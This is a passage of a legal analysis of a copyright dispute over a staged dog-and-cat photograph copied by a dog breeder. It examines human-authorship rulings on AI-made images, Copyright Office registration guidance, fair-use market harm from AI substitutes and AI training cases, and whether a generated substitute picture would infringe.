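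*Copyright Regenerated* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2024) proposes using generative models to help measure how original a work is, which could make AI's ability to produce a picture matter under existing law. A model trained on a vast number of works learns the patterns they share, so the features it produces most readily are likely to be generic, and copyright gives generic features little or no protection. This is probably the most respectable use of the breeder's observation, but it would affect how much of a picture copyright covers and would not usually leave the whole picture unprotected.

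The result would also depend on the prompt. Goldman made a version of Vedros's picture by giving ChatGPT a paraphrase of Brann's description, including the cat, the direction of the animals' gaze and the collar beside the scale. His prompt included Vedros's choices, so the output is no evidence that those choices are commonplace. A fairer experiment would be to ask many times for a picture for an article on overweight dogs and count how often a discarded collar appears.

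Vedros's photograph would pass even the stricter test that Kaiser and colleagues propose. Someone put the collar, the scale and the cat in the scene, and the collar supplies part of the joke. Vedros could not fully control where the animals looked, but a photographer who sets up such a scene and waits for both to look at the dial is in much the same position as the one waiting for the fish. Vedros's picture is far closer to Sarony's portrait than to Cruz's snapshot.

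The picture was a commission, and the sources do not report whether Vedros or the advertiser thought of the joke. *Burrow-Giles* suggests that who thought of it would not matter much. The justices quoted an English judge who, in a case about a group portrait of Australian cricketers, described the author as the person who "has actually formed the picture" by putting people in position. An advertiser that only suggested a dog on a scale would have contributed an idea without forming the picture.

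Even if Brann had thought the photograph barely creative, the breeder would have lost. Courts give pictures with few creative choices a "thin" copyright. In a dispute over two advertising photographs of the same blue vodka bottle, an appeals court held in 2003 that the first photographer could not stop another from taking a nearly identical shot. Kaiser and colleagues read that case to mean that only something like copying and pasting would infringe such a copyright. The dentist can't stop other dentists from photographing smiles in close-up, but he can stop them from taking his pictures off his website. The breeder took Vedros's photograph itself, which would infringe even a thin copyright.

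## Do the rulings against copyright in AI-made images help the breeder?

The rulings don't help the breeder, because they concern pictures made by AI, and Vedros made his with a camera. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the case the breeder cited, even contains a passage that hurts the breeder's argument. A defendant who had copied a more recent picture could make better use of them, by arguing that the plaintiff's picture came from an image generator.

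### What *Thaler* decided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a generative AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. He wrote on the form that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it. Thaler lost in a federal district court in 2023 and again in March 2025 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Justia's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reproduces the appeals court's opinion.

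The court held that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects a work only if a human being authored it "in the first instance". The Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett worked out the meaning from its other provisions. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, the copyright's length usually depends on when the author dies, and a surviving spouse or children can inherit certain rights. None of this makes sense for a machine, and the Act treats machines as tools where it mentions them. Millett did not make any one of these traits a requirement, noting that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when they could not own the copyrights.

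Thaler pointed out that corporations can already be authors when their employees make works for hire. Millett answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered" the author, which gives the employer the rights in something a human being made. The Creativity Machine had no such rights to pass on.

The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, since the Act was enough to settle the case. Nor did it decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author. He had told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, and did not claim to have directed the machine until he was in court, which was too late. *Thaler* therefore did not settle how much a person must contribute to a picture made with AI. Millett wrote that people can have copyright in works they make with AI's help, and that disputes over how much help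 is too much were "neither here nor there" in a case where the only listed author was a machine.

The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). In declining, the Court did not endorse the lower court's reasoning. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case.

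### Why the breeder could not use it

Whether a work meets the human authorship requirement depends on who or what made it. If Thaler had painted "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" by hand, he would have had a copyright in it, even though his machine could have produced the same picture.

The breeder's reasoning would also have helped Thaler. If copyright depended on who or what could have made a picture, he could have argued that his deserved protection because a competent painter could have made it. The D.C. Circuit did not ask whether a painter could have made Thaler's picture, and Brann had no more reason to ask whether a machine could have taken Vedros's photograph.

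An early passage in the opinion hurts the breeder's case. Quoting the Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle*, Millett wrote that Congress grants copyright "to encourage the production of works that others might reproduce more cheaply". A staged photograph of a dog and a cat costs a good deal to make and almost nothing to copy, so without copyright few people would pay for one. The breeder argued for removing protection because imitation is cheap, which the court it cited had described as a reason for protection. The passage was background to the holding, and it concerns copying rather than generating something similar from scratch, but the breeder had copied the photograph.

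### Works made partly with AI

*Thaler* did not decide how much a person must contribute, so the most detailed official guidance comes from the Copyright Office. The Office's January 2025 report on whether AI output can have copyright found existing law adequate and recommended no change. It concluded that prompts alone do not give a user of the generators then available enough control to be the author of the result. A person can still own the parts she contributed herself, such as a drawing that she fed into the generator and remains visible in the output, as well as her creative arrangement of generated material or creative changes to it. She also keeps her copyright when she uses AI as an aid, for instance to clean up a photograph.

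The report does not bind judges, but the Office applies the same approach when it decides what to register. In a 2026 court brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. Copyright Office said it has registered thousands of works made using AI. One was the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, by Kristina Kashtanova. The Office had registered the whole book before it learned that the pictures came from Midjourney, an image generator. It replaced the registration with one that covered the text and how Kashtanova had selected and arranged the pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

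"A Single Piece of American Cheese" shows that a single image can also qualify. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, generated a starting picture and edited it about 35 times, each time marking an area, describing what he wanted there and choosing among the results. The Office first refused registration but granted it on January 30, 2025, after he explained the process and supplied a time-lapse video. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Copying the whole image would probably infringe that copyright, but copying only one generated fragment probably would not.

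### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

A lawsuit by Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, is the first to test in court whether prompting counts as authorship. In 2022 he used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture of women in Victorian dress performing an opera, which won an award at the state fair. He entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he eventually accepted one, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

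His application for registration named him as the author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made the news and the Office found out. It offered to consider registering his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He declined, the Office refused the application, and he sued in September 2024. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he later hired the lawyer who represented Thaler.

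*Filling the Gap Left by Thaler as to When an AI-Generated Work* (2025), a legal news article, summarizes Allen's motion for summary judgment. Allen argues that copyright requires only slight creativity, and that he supplied it by choosing the scene, colors, style and era. He compares Midjourney to the camera in *Burrow-Giles*, where the photographer also used a machine to realize his idea. The Copyright Office asks whether a human supplied the "traditional elements of authorship", and Allen accuses it of inventing this test from remarks its head made in the 1960s. He also argues that courts have long protected lucky photographs without asking whether the photographer controlled the result.

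The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that Allen had supplied ideas and Midjourney had supplied the expression. It compared him to a collector who tells a painter what he wants and accepts one of several attempts, which doesn't make him the author. It also argued that the 624 attempts counted against him, because someone who controlled the picture would not have needed so many. Under *Feist*, effort doesn't count toward copyright anyway.

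The Office's best evidence is what Midjourney did with other people's prompts. One user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and got four different pictures. Several showed bunnies with high ears, one bunny was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. Midjourney warned in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. If the same prompt can lead to such different pictures, it is hard to credit its writer with the pose, the light or the composition.

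Allen's comparison with lucky photographs is harder to answer. Alex Cruz, who photographed an arrest on his phone, chose little except the moment, yet he could sue a broadcaster that copied his whole picture. The Office correctly replies that a photographer does not own every element the camera records, such as a subject's face or a church in the background. But Cruz still got a copyright, while Allen got nothing for choosing one picture out of thousands. The Office can fairly say that Cruz decided where to stand and when to press the button, and that these decisions fixed what the picture showed. This does distinguish him from Allen, but by less than the gap between full protection and none would suggest.

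The Third Circuit's decision in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), which binds Brann on this point, also favors the Office's view. The court held that a man could be the author of a map a printer had prepared for him, because he had directed the work in specific detail. But the printer's part had to be "rote or mechanical transcription". An image generator that determines the faces and the lighting does much more than that.

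A win for the Office might not settle the matter for long. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, so the court can't compare them with the picture. The judge must also give some deference to the Office's findings about how Midjourney works, though he decides for himself what "author" means. The Office also notes that the case does not concern newer generators, released from early 2025 onward, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. A user who tells such a tool to move the cat to the left has a better claim to have decided where the cat is.

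The latest filing publicly listed in Allen's lawsuit is Allen's reply of February 27, 2026, and no ruling is listed on either side's motion. Neither outcome would have helped the breeder, because the lawsuit is about what a person must add to a machine's work, and no machine generated any part of Vedros's photograph.

### If the plaintiff's picture really was AI-made

If a photographer sued over a picture from 2025, the website's owner could argue that she had generated it with AI. Unlike the breeder's argument, this is a good defense if it is true. Goldman's ChatGPT version of Vedros's picture shows why. He contributed little more than a prompt, so in the Copyright Office's view he would have almost no basis for suing anyone who copied it.

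The plaintiff must show human authorship, because without it she has no valid copyright. The website would therefore not have the burden of proof on this point, as the breeder did on fair use. But if the plaintiff registered early enough, her certificate would carry the presumption of validity that Vedros lacked, and the website would need evidence to overcome it. A remark that the picture looks artificial would probably not be enough. Data in the image file that identified a generator would be enough, as would an admission by the photographer under questioning. She would then have to prove with other evidence that she made the picture.

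Even with proof that she used AI, the court would still have to decide which parts of the picture she made and whether the website copied them. Suppose she photographed a dog on a scale and had a generator add the cat. A website that copied the whole picture would be liable for copying her photograph of the dog unless it had another defense, but one that cropped the picture to just the cat might have copied nothing she owned. If she had instead generated the whole picture from a prompt and only removed a speck of dust, either website would win without needing fair use.

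### What an applicant has to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to identify and exclude AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it. The same rule applies to other material the applicant can't claim, such as the text of an old novel reissued with a new introduction. A brief statement is enough, and applicants don't have to list every tool or work out percentages. The line between trivial and substantial is still vague. The Office told Allen that closer cases might come, but that his was not close because Midjourney generated nearly the whole picture.

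The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. It caught Allen because he had won a prize. A commercial photographer who leaves out the generated cat will probably not be asked about it unless she sues someone and the defendant's lawyer raises it.

Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a certificate that contains inaccurate information still supports a lawsuit unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, would have refused registration if she had known. When a defendant alleges both, the judge must ask the Register whether she would have refused.

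In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the knowledge condition protects honest mistakes about the law as well as about the facts. A photographer who did not know that she had to disclose the generated cat could therefore keep her registration. But the Court added that judges need not believe every claim of ignorance, and that willful blindness can count as knowledge. The Office published its guidance on AI material in March 2023, and a professional who regularly registers pictures will find it harder each year to claim that she had never heard of it.

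On the second condition, the Office's treatment of Allen and Kashtanova suggests that it would refuse a claim to a whole picture if an AI generator had made a substantial part of it. It would probably still have registered a photograph with a small AI repair, so the omission would not harm the registration.

A plaintiff who fails on both conditions loses the registration she needs to sue. The Office's brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created. The photographer would still own the copyright in whatever she made herself and could apply again with an accurate form, but the new registration might come too late for some remedies. She would do better to correct the record before any dispute, which the Office allows through a supplementary registration.

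### What records would help

A photographer can answer the accusation most easily with evidence from the shoot, such as the camera's original files, the frames taken just before and after the published one, and the layered editing file. For a staged picture like Vedros's, there would also be bills for the studio and the animals, emails with the client, and people who were in the room. A single file can be faked, and generators will get better at this, but it is much harder to fabricate dozens of failed frames and produce an animal handler who remembers the shoot.

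Someone who did use AI needs a record of her own part in the work. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* advises artists to keep careful notes of the human input at every step. Keirsey used a time-lapse video to persuade the Copyright Office to reverse its decision. Allen, by contrast, kept his prompts secret because he said revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick.

Vedros would hardly have needed any of this, because the age of his picture would be enough to defeat the accusation. The same is true of most photographs taken before about 2022, including many of the old blog pictures that people are now suing over.

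For newer works, defendants have begun to ask about plaintiffs' own use of AI. In Disney, Universal and Warner Bros.'s copyright suit against Midjourney, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered the studios to hand over some data on their use of AI, Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests because the material was either irrelevant or protected as lawyers' preparation for the case. The order did not decide whether any of the studios' works lacked a human author, and Midjourney may want the data for other arguments. A film studio can afford to answer such requests, but for a photographer suing over one picture on a blog, collecting the files and answering questions about them could cost more than the license fee she lost.

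## If AI can supply a substitute, does copying still harm the market?

Brann rejected the AI argument as a denial of copyright itself. Reed Smith reports it as a narrower argument about market effect. On that reading, Vedros would keep his copyright and could still enforce it against anyone whose copying cost him money. The breeder would be arguing only that its own copying cost him nothing, because a free substitute was available.

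Brann based his finding of market harm on what would happen if Vedros's customers stopped paying him. In the passages that Goldman and Reed Smith quote, he did not address the narrower claim that they would have stopped anyway.

### Why copying might cost the photographer nothing

Suppose that any blogger who wants a funny picture of an overweight dog can generate one for free. If the law forbids bloggers to copy Vedros's photograph, they use a generator instead of paying him. His income is the same as if the law had let them copy it, so the copying has not harmed him.

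This is a better argument than the breeder's point about its 43 views, which fails once a court considers many websites copying in the same way. If each lost fee is zero, the total loss is zero however many websites copy. The argument also answers Brann's concern about incentives, since excusing the copying would not discourage a photographer whose customers had already left. Goldman gives it some support, because he thought the picture he got from ChatGPT worked "perfectly fine" as an illustration for a blog post.

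The argument is weakest where it infers that a cheap substitute would reduce the photograph's license fee to zero. Customers who don't care which picture they get will take the free one, but others may still prefer the photograph. Goldman himself found Vedros's picture slightly more effective than his ChatGPT version, and a company spending heavily on an advertisement might well pay for that slight advantage. Copying by bloggers can prevent that sale, because an advertiser who wants a fresh image has less reason to license one that already appears on hundreds of websites.

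Cheap substitutes also existed long before AI. Plenty of free or nearly free dog pictures were available in 2016, and the breeder could not have defended itself by pointing to them. If a cheap substitute excused copying, anyone could copy a new detective novel because the early Sherlock Holmes stories are free. Copyright would then protect only works that have no close substitutes, and the owners of those works can already charge the most.

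The breeder copied Vedros's photograph instead of using an AI substitute. Under the argument, the chance that Vedros could have lost the sale to competition from a generated picture would excuse a different kind of loss, in which a customer gets his work without paying for it.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas of the Third Circuit, sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, counted a similar fact against the copier in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the dispute over legal headnotes. He wrote that Thomson Reuters had created nothing that Ross "could not have created for itself" or paid a contractor to create without infringing. The public therefore did not need Ross to copy to get a good research tool. By the same reasoning, readers lose little when the law stops a blogger from copying a picture if he can easily generate one.

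The breeder would also have needed evidence that people no longer paid for pictures like this one, and neither Goldman nor Reed Smith reports any.

### An example with license fees

Suppose that before image generators existed, 1,000 businesses a year each paid a photographer $50 to use a picture. Once generators become available, 800 of those businesses switch to generated pictures, and the photographer cuts his fee to $20 to keep the other 200. This invented example separates the effect of AI from the effect of copying.

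| | Before AI substitutes | After AI substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers a year | 1,000 | 200 |
| License fee | $50 | $20 |
| Yearly income if nobody copies | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Yearly income if every customer copies | $0 | $0 |
| Yearly loss from copying | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss from one customer who copies | $50 | $20 |

Competition from AI costs the photographer $46,000 a year, and someone who copies his picture is not responsible for that loss. But widespread copying would still take the remaining $4,000. Under the fourth factor, he has a market with or without AI competition, and widespread copying would destroy it either way.

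The amount he loses to one copier changes much more, falling from $50 to $20, or to nothing if the copier is one of the 800 who would otherwise have used a generator. A court could therefore fairly award a photographer less money because AI substitutes exist, but their existence is a poor reason to find that the copier did not infringe. The breeder's argument would work as a defense only if the second column fell to zero. If it fell close to zero, a judge could reasonably give market effect little weight, but the breeder would still have lost on the purpose of its use.

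The award may not even be smaller in Vedros's case. The breeder posted the picture in 2016, so a court estimating the fee the breeder should have paid would probably start with the first column.

### The same fact in the hands of copyright owners

Authors and publishers who sue AI developers also argue that AI output replaces human work, but they call this a harm. Their theory, market dilution, is that a model can produce so many competing works that sales of human-made works fall, even if no output copies a particular work. They attribute the harm to copying because the developer copied their works to train the model.

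A photographer can make this argument and still reject the breeder's. In the example, he could blame the developer for the $46,000 loss and the copiers for the $4,000 loss. The breeder built no image generator, so it did not cause the $46,000 loss and cannot use it to excuse the $4,000 loss. But proving to one court that generators have ruined his market is risky for the photographer, because the next website owner he sues will cite that as evidence that his license fee should be tiny.

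Four authorities from the first half of 2025 discuss market harm from AI training: Bibas's decision in *Ross*, the pre-publication version of a Copyright Office report, released in May, and two decisions from the federal trial court in San Francisco, dated June 23 and June 25 (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, 2025, *Fair Use and AI Training*). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled on the training of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on the training of Meta's Llama models. Book authors sued in both cases, and both judges found the training highly transformative and fair on the facts before them.

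The four disagree about which losses count:

| | Lost fees for training licenses | Competition from AI output that copies nothing |
|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | Count | Not at issue |
| Copyright Office | Count where licensing is available or feasible | Counts |
| *Bartz* | Do not count | Does not count |
| *Kadrey* | Do not count | Counts, if the owner has evidence |

### Lost fees for training

Thomson Reuters refused Ross's request for a license to Westlaw, its legal research service, because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers from a contractor, whose lawyers had based the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. Bibas considered the market for legal research platforms, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and the potential market for data to train legal AI. He held that an effect on the potential market was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters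 had used its own headnotes as training data. He ruled against Ross because it had not shown that these markets did not exist or would not suffer. In 2023 he had planned to leave the question to a jury, but he wrote that his earlier doubts no longer persuaded him.

The Third Circuit affirmed his decision on September 29, 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the judges saw a fast-growing market in which AI developers would pay to train on headnotes. They also held that a lack of licenses to outside companies does not disprove a market. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which goes too far. The Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly. (Mills also has the Third Circuit affirming *Bartz*,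 a California case that ended in a settlement.)

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. The usual objection to counting them is that the reasoning is circular, because an owner could always claim the unpaid fee as market harm before the court had decided whether the copier owed it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, interprets *Kadrey* to mean that courts may not presume a market for training data and that plaintiffs must show both the market and the harm. Bibas had put the burden on the defendant. The Copyright Office was closer to Bibas, since it thought unlicensed training should count against a developer who could have obtained licenses.

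Part of this disagreement comes from the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. A copyright owner has no right to charge for a transformative fair use, so Chhabria did not treat the lost licensing fee as a harm. Bibas had found that Ross's use was not transformative, which made it easier to count the lost fee as a harm.

For a copied photograph, both approaches lead to the same result. The breeder's use was not transformative, and businesses paid for pictures to put above their articles long before image generators existed, so Vedros's lost fee would count even under Chhabria's reasoning. The Third Circuit's point about missing licenses also helps Vedros, who may have had no standard licensing program for this picture. Blogs can still be a potential market for a photographer who has not yet licensed a picture to them.

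### Market dilution

The *Bartz* plaintiffs argued that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with their own. According to Mass Law Blog, Judge Alsup compared this to a complaint about teaching "schoolchildren to write well". Schoolchildren also learn from books and may grow up to write competing ones, and the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

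According to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026), Chhabria wrote two days later that Alsup had "brush[ed] aside" the concern about market harm. Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren failed because a person who learns to write well may produce a few books in a lifetime, while a model lets one person produce countless books with very little time or creativity. He expected the harm to vary with the kind of work and thought market dilution could often outweigh even a highly transformative purpose.

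Meta won anyway, because the authors had hardly argued dilution and offered only speculation about it. Winters and Mechling (2025), two lawyers, quote Chhabria as saying that any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have been enough to avoid summary judgment. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) points out that the dilution discussion was dicta, remarks a judge did not need to make to decide the case, so other courts can ignore it more easily than a holding. But it showed later plaintiffs what to bring, and Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* calls it a roadmap.

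The Copyright Office had already accepted the dilution theory in its May report, while conceding that it was untested. It relied on the fourth factor's wording, which refers to the "effect" of a use on the potential market without limiting it to lost sales caused by copies. It also worried about the speed and volume of AI output. The report does not bind judges, and Alsup took the opposite view a month later.

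Alsup and Chhabria disagree about what the fourth factor protects. Chhabria thinks it protects the incentive to create, and a novelist who loses half her readers to generated novels loses the same income whether or not those novels contain any of her sentences. Alsup thinks copyright gives her rights only over her own expression, so she cannot complain about rivals who use none of it. I think Chhabria has the better reading of the word "effect", but his approach makes the lawfulness of copying depend on competition that would be lawful if it came from another human writer.

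Mass Law Blog objects that dilution revives the circular reasoning about lost fees, and suggests that Congress could address the problem better through collective or compulsory licensing. The circularity objection applies more to training fees than to dilution, because lost book sales are a real loss whatever a court decides about the fees.

The theory is also harder to use in Pennsylvania because the Third Circuit, in *UpCodes*, counted only substitution by the copy itself. A strict reading of that decision leaves little room for competition from pictures that copy nothing. In the *Ross* appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other copyright owners urged the court to recognize dilution as a harm. The case was a poor fit for that position because Ross's system wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's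 Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before oral argument that Ross also competed more directly with the plaintiff than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do.

The Third Circuit emphasized that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect such cases to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Bartz* will not produce an appeals court ruling on dilution, because Anthropic settled it for $1.5 billion and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Music publishers are still suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in late October, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Those categories matter because a model that reproduces a lyric replaces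 the original directly, while one that writes a new song can harm the original's market only through dilution.

### What image generators have done to demand

Stock photographs, which agencies license to many customers for general use, look especially vulnerable to dilution because a customer who needs a picture of a dog on a scale often doesn't care who made it. Two early studies measured how AI image generators affected the related market for commissioned images, and neither found the collapse that the breeder's argument requires.

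*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the sudden leak of an advanced image generator as a natural experiment. It compared the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a group the leak should not have affected (a difference-in-differences design). The average price fell, but the number of orders rose so much that total revenue grew. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, not expensive commercial ones, and established creators kept most of the market.

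The result supports the example's assumption that AI lowers fees without eliminating them. But Vedros is in a worse position than the creators in the study, who could use the generator to fill more orders at lower cost. A photographer licensing a picture from 2007 has already paid for the shoot, so he faces the lower price without that saving. His customers are also commercial, and commercial orders did not drive the growth.

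*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) compared image-related work with other work on online freelance markets, before and after the release of the first public text-to-image model. The estimated changes in four measures of demand, supply and matching between clients and freelancers ranged from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 9%. After ChatGPT launched, they ranged from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 7%. The study suggested that image generators were not yet powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of freelance jobs.

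Both studies are from 2023, and generators have improved greatly since then. Neither study measured sales of stock licenses, so they cannot show what a picture like Vedros's would earn in 2026. A website making the breeder's argument today would need an agency's sales records for comparable pictures from before and after 2022, with sales to advertisers separated from sales to small blogs. A photographer alleging dilution would need much the same records. He would also have to show that generators caused the decline, perhaps by comparing sales of generic animal pictures with sales of news photographs, which generated scenes cannot replace.

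## Could the breeder lawfully have used an AI-made picture instead?

The breeder probably could have lawfully used a picture from one of today's image generators if it had asked only for an overweight dog on a scale. The legal risk increases as the request includes more of Vedros's photograph.

### Goldman's experiment

Goldman used ChatGPT to generate a version of the photograph from a two-sentence paraphrase of Brann's description. The scale in the picture showed the weight to two decimal places, and its numbers were upside down. Goldman thought a few more prompts would have fixed these flaws.

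He concluded that generative AI should make lawsuits like Vedros's unnecessary, since a blogger who can generate a "non-infringing substitute" in a few clicks would copy a photograph only out of ignorance of the law. He also expects such lawsuits to increase demand for generated pictures, so he doubts that this one helps photographers as a group. PetaPixel reports that Rob Freund, a California lawyer, also said on X that the breeder would probably have been legally fine using a generated image.

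They are likely right about most generated pictures. But Goldman's picture is not the safest example, because he wrote the prompt from a description of Vedros's photograph, which, as he noted, may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

### What Vedros would have to prove

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas from copyright. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, gives the example of a painting of a comet over a beach at sunset. Anyone may paint that scene, and each painter owns only their brushstrokes and choices of color, shading and composition. If an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, courts deny protection even to the expression, because owning it would amount to owning the idea.

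There are many ways to photograph an overweight dog on a scale, so Vedros would not lose his copyright under this last rule. But he would have trouble saying where his idea ends and his expression begins. "An overweight dog on a scale" is plainly an idea and the exact image he published is plainly expression, but "a dog and a cat both reading the scale, with the dog's collar lying beside it" is somewhere between them. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930, in a case about a play, that nobody had ever been able to fix this boundary and nobody ever could.

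Vedros would also have to prove both that the breeder copied his work and that the copy was substantially similar to it, meaning that it took enough of his protected expression. Copying only his ideas would not be infringement, and neither would creating a similar picture independently.

Defendants rarely admit to copying, so courts usually infer it from similarities between the two works and from the defendant's access to the original, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it. Very close similarity can make up for weak evidence of access. In 1976 a judge even held that George Harrison had copied a song subconsciously.

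### A prompt that states only the idea

If the breeder had never seen Vedros's photograph and had typed "an overweight dog standing on a scale" into an image generator, it would have taken nothing from Vedros, and the picture would most likely have shown a different dog in a different room. Lemley, who represents the image generator company Stability AI in copyright lawsuits, expects outputs to only rarely resemble any particular work in the training data.

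However, a model sometimes memorizes a work and reproduces it, which is more likely when the prompt points to that particular work. In an experiment Lemley ran with several computer scientists, ChatGPT wrote something not much like Harry Potter when given a general request for a story about children at a wizarding school. But it produced several pages of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word when the prompt included the book's first paragraph.

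A prompt about an overweight dog gives the model no such pointer. If the picture still showed a cat reading the scale and a discarded collar, the collar would be good evidence of copying, because a detail that odd is unlikely to appear by chance. The four invented telephone subscribers in *Feist* were similar evidence.

Vedros would still have to show access to his photograph. The breeder had none of its own, so Vedros would have to argue that the model's training supplied it. Developers train image models on enormous collections of images. The photo agency Getty Images accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million photographs for training, in a lawsuit that survived a motion to dismiss in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). But Vedros would need evidence that his photograph was in the training data for the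 model the breeder had used, and he would probably need a court order to get it from the developer.

Evidence that the picture was online might not be enough to prove access. Lemley writes that courts have largely accepted a work's presence somewhere on the internet as proof. But Debevoise reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since become stricter about what plaintiffs must allege. Courts also have not settled whether an AI developer's access counts against a user who never saw the work.

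If Vedros could prove all this, the breeder could be liable for publishing the memorized photograph even if it did not know the photograph existed, because copyright infringement does not require intent. The AI developer would be the more natural defendant, since it chose the training data and its system made the copy. Film studios, for example, are suing the developer Midjourney over pictures of their characters.

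### A prompt that lists the photograph's details

Suppose the breeder had found Vedros's photograph online and described it to ChatGPT much as Goldman did. Access would be easy to prove, because the breeder's chat history would probably contain the description. The breeder could not claim independent creation, so the dispute would be about whether the details it took were protected.

The breeder would argue that a two-sentence prompt can convey only ideas. The breeder asked for a dog, a cat, a scale and a collar, and the generator determined the breed, the room, the light, the camera angle and the animals' expressions. *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018) supports this argument. A photographer had posed Michael Jordan leaping toward a basket with his legs spread like a ballet dancer's, and Nike later made its own photograph of Jordan in a similar leap. The Ninth Circuit held that Nike had taken the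 general idea of the pose but not the photographer's expression of it, because the position of Jordan's limbs, the setting and the composition all differed.

Vedros would answer that he had invented the scene, much as Sarony had arranged his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Each element is commonplace, but copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of such elements. Kaplan also said a jury could find infringement in *Mannion*, the beer advertisement case.

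The selection and arrangement argument has limits. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes a January ruling for Paramount in a suit over *Top Gun*. The Ninth Circuit filtered out the unprotected elements before comparing the works and took a narrow view of the plaintiffs' selection and arrangement theory. If a judge did the same here, the dog, the cat and the scale would not count individually in the comparison. Vedros would have to rely on how he combined them, and above all on the collar.

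The breeder would probably win if the generated picture differed from Vedros's photograph in framing, light and setting, but it could not count on an early dismissal. It could also have avoided most of the risk by showing an overweight dog without the cat or the collar, since a post on canine obesity does not need either one.

Lemley suggests that people may be free to study a finished AI-made image and write their own prompts to get something similar. Copyright in such an image covers at most whatever creativity came from the owner's prompt, so someone who writes a different prompt may have copied nothing protected. This argument doesn't help the breeder, because Vedros made his picture with a camera and his copyright covers the picture itself.

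### The photograph uploaded for the tool to restyle

The riskiest option for the breeder would have been to upload Vedros's photograph and ask for a cartoon version. The upload makes a complete copy before the tool generates anything. The cartoon may keep the animals' outlines and positions and the photograph's framing, which are much closer to protected expression than a verbal description is. The cartoon would also be an adaptation, which normally needs the copyright owner's permission. Vedros could easily show access, because the uploaded file would be his photograph.

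The breeder might argue that it had uploaded the picture only to extract the unprotected idea. Courts have excused some copying of this kind. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to copy Sega's software to study its unprotected parts, but only because the company had no other way to access them. The breeder could have typed the idea in a few words, so it would not have needed to upload the picture.

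Fair use might not protect the cartoon either. A cartoon of Vedros's scene above a post recommending dog food would have a purpose too close to the original's, much as Warhol's reworked portrait of Prince did.

The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court, a German appeals court, reached a more permissive result on April 2, 2026, in another case about a dog photo. The photographer specialized in underwater pictures of dogs diving for toys. According to Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo*, a former business partner who ran a dog school uploaded one of her pictures to an AI tool, generated a new image and posted it on his website. She asked for a preliminary injunction, and the court upheld the lower court's refusal to grant one.

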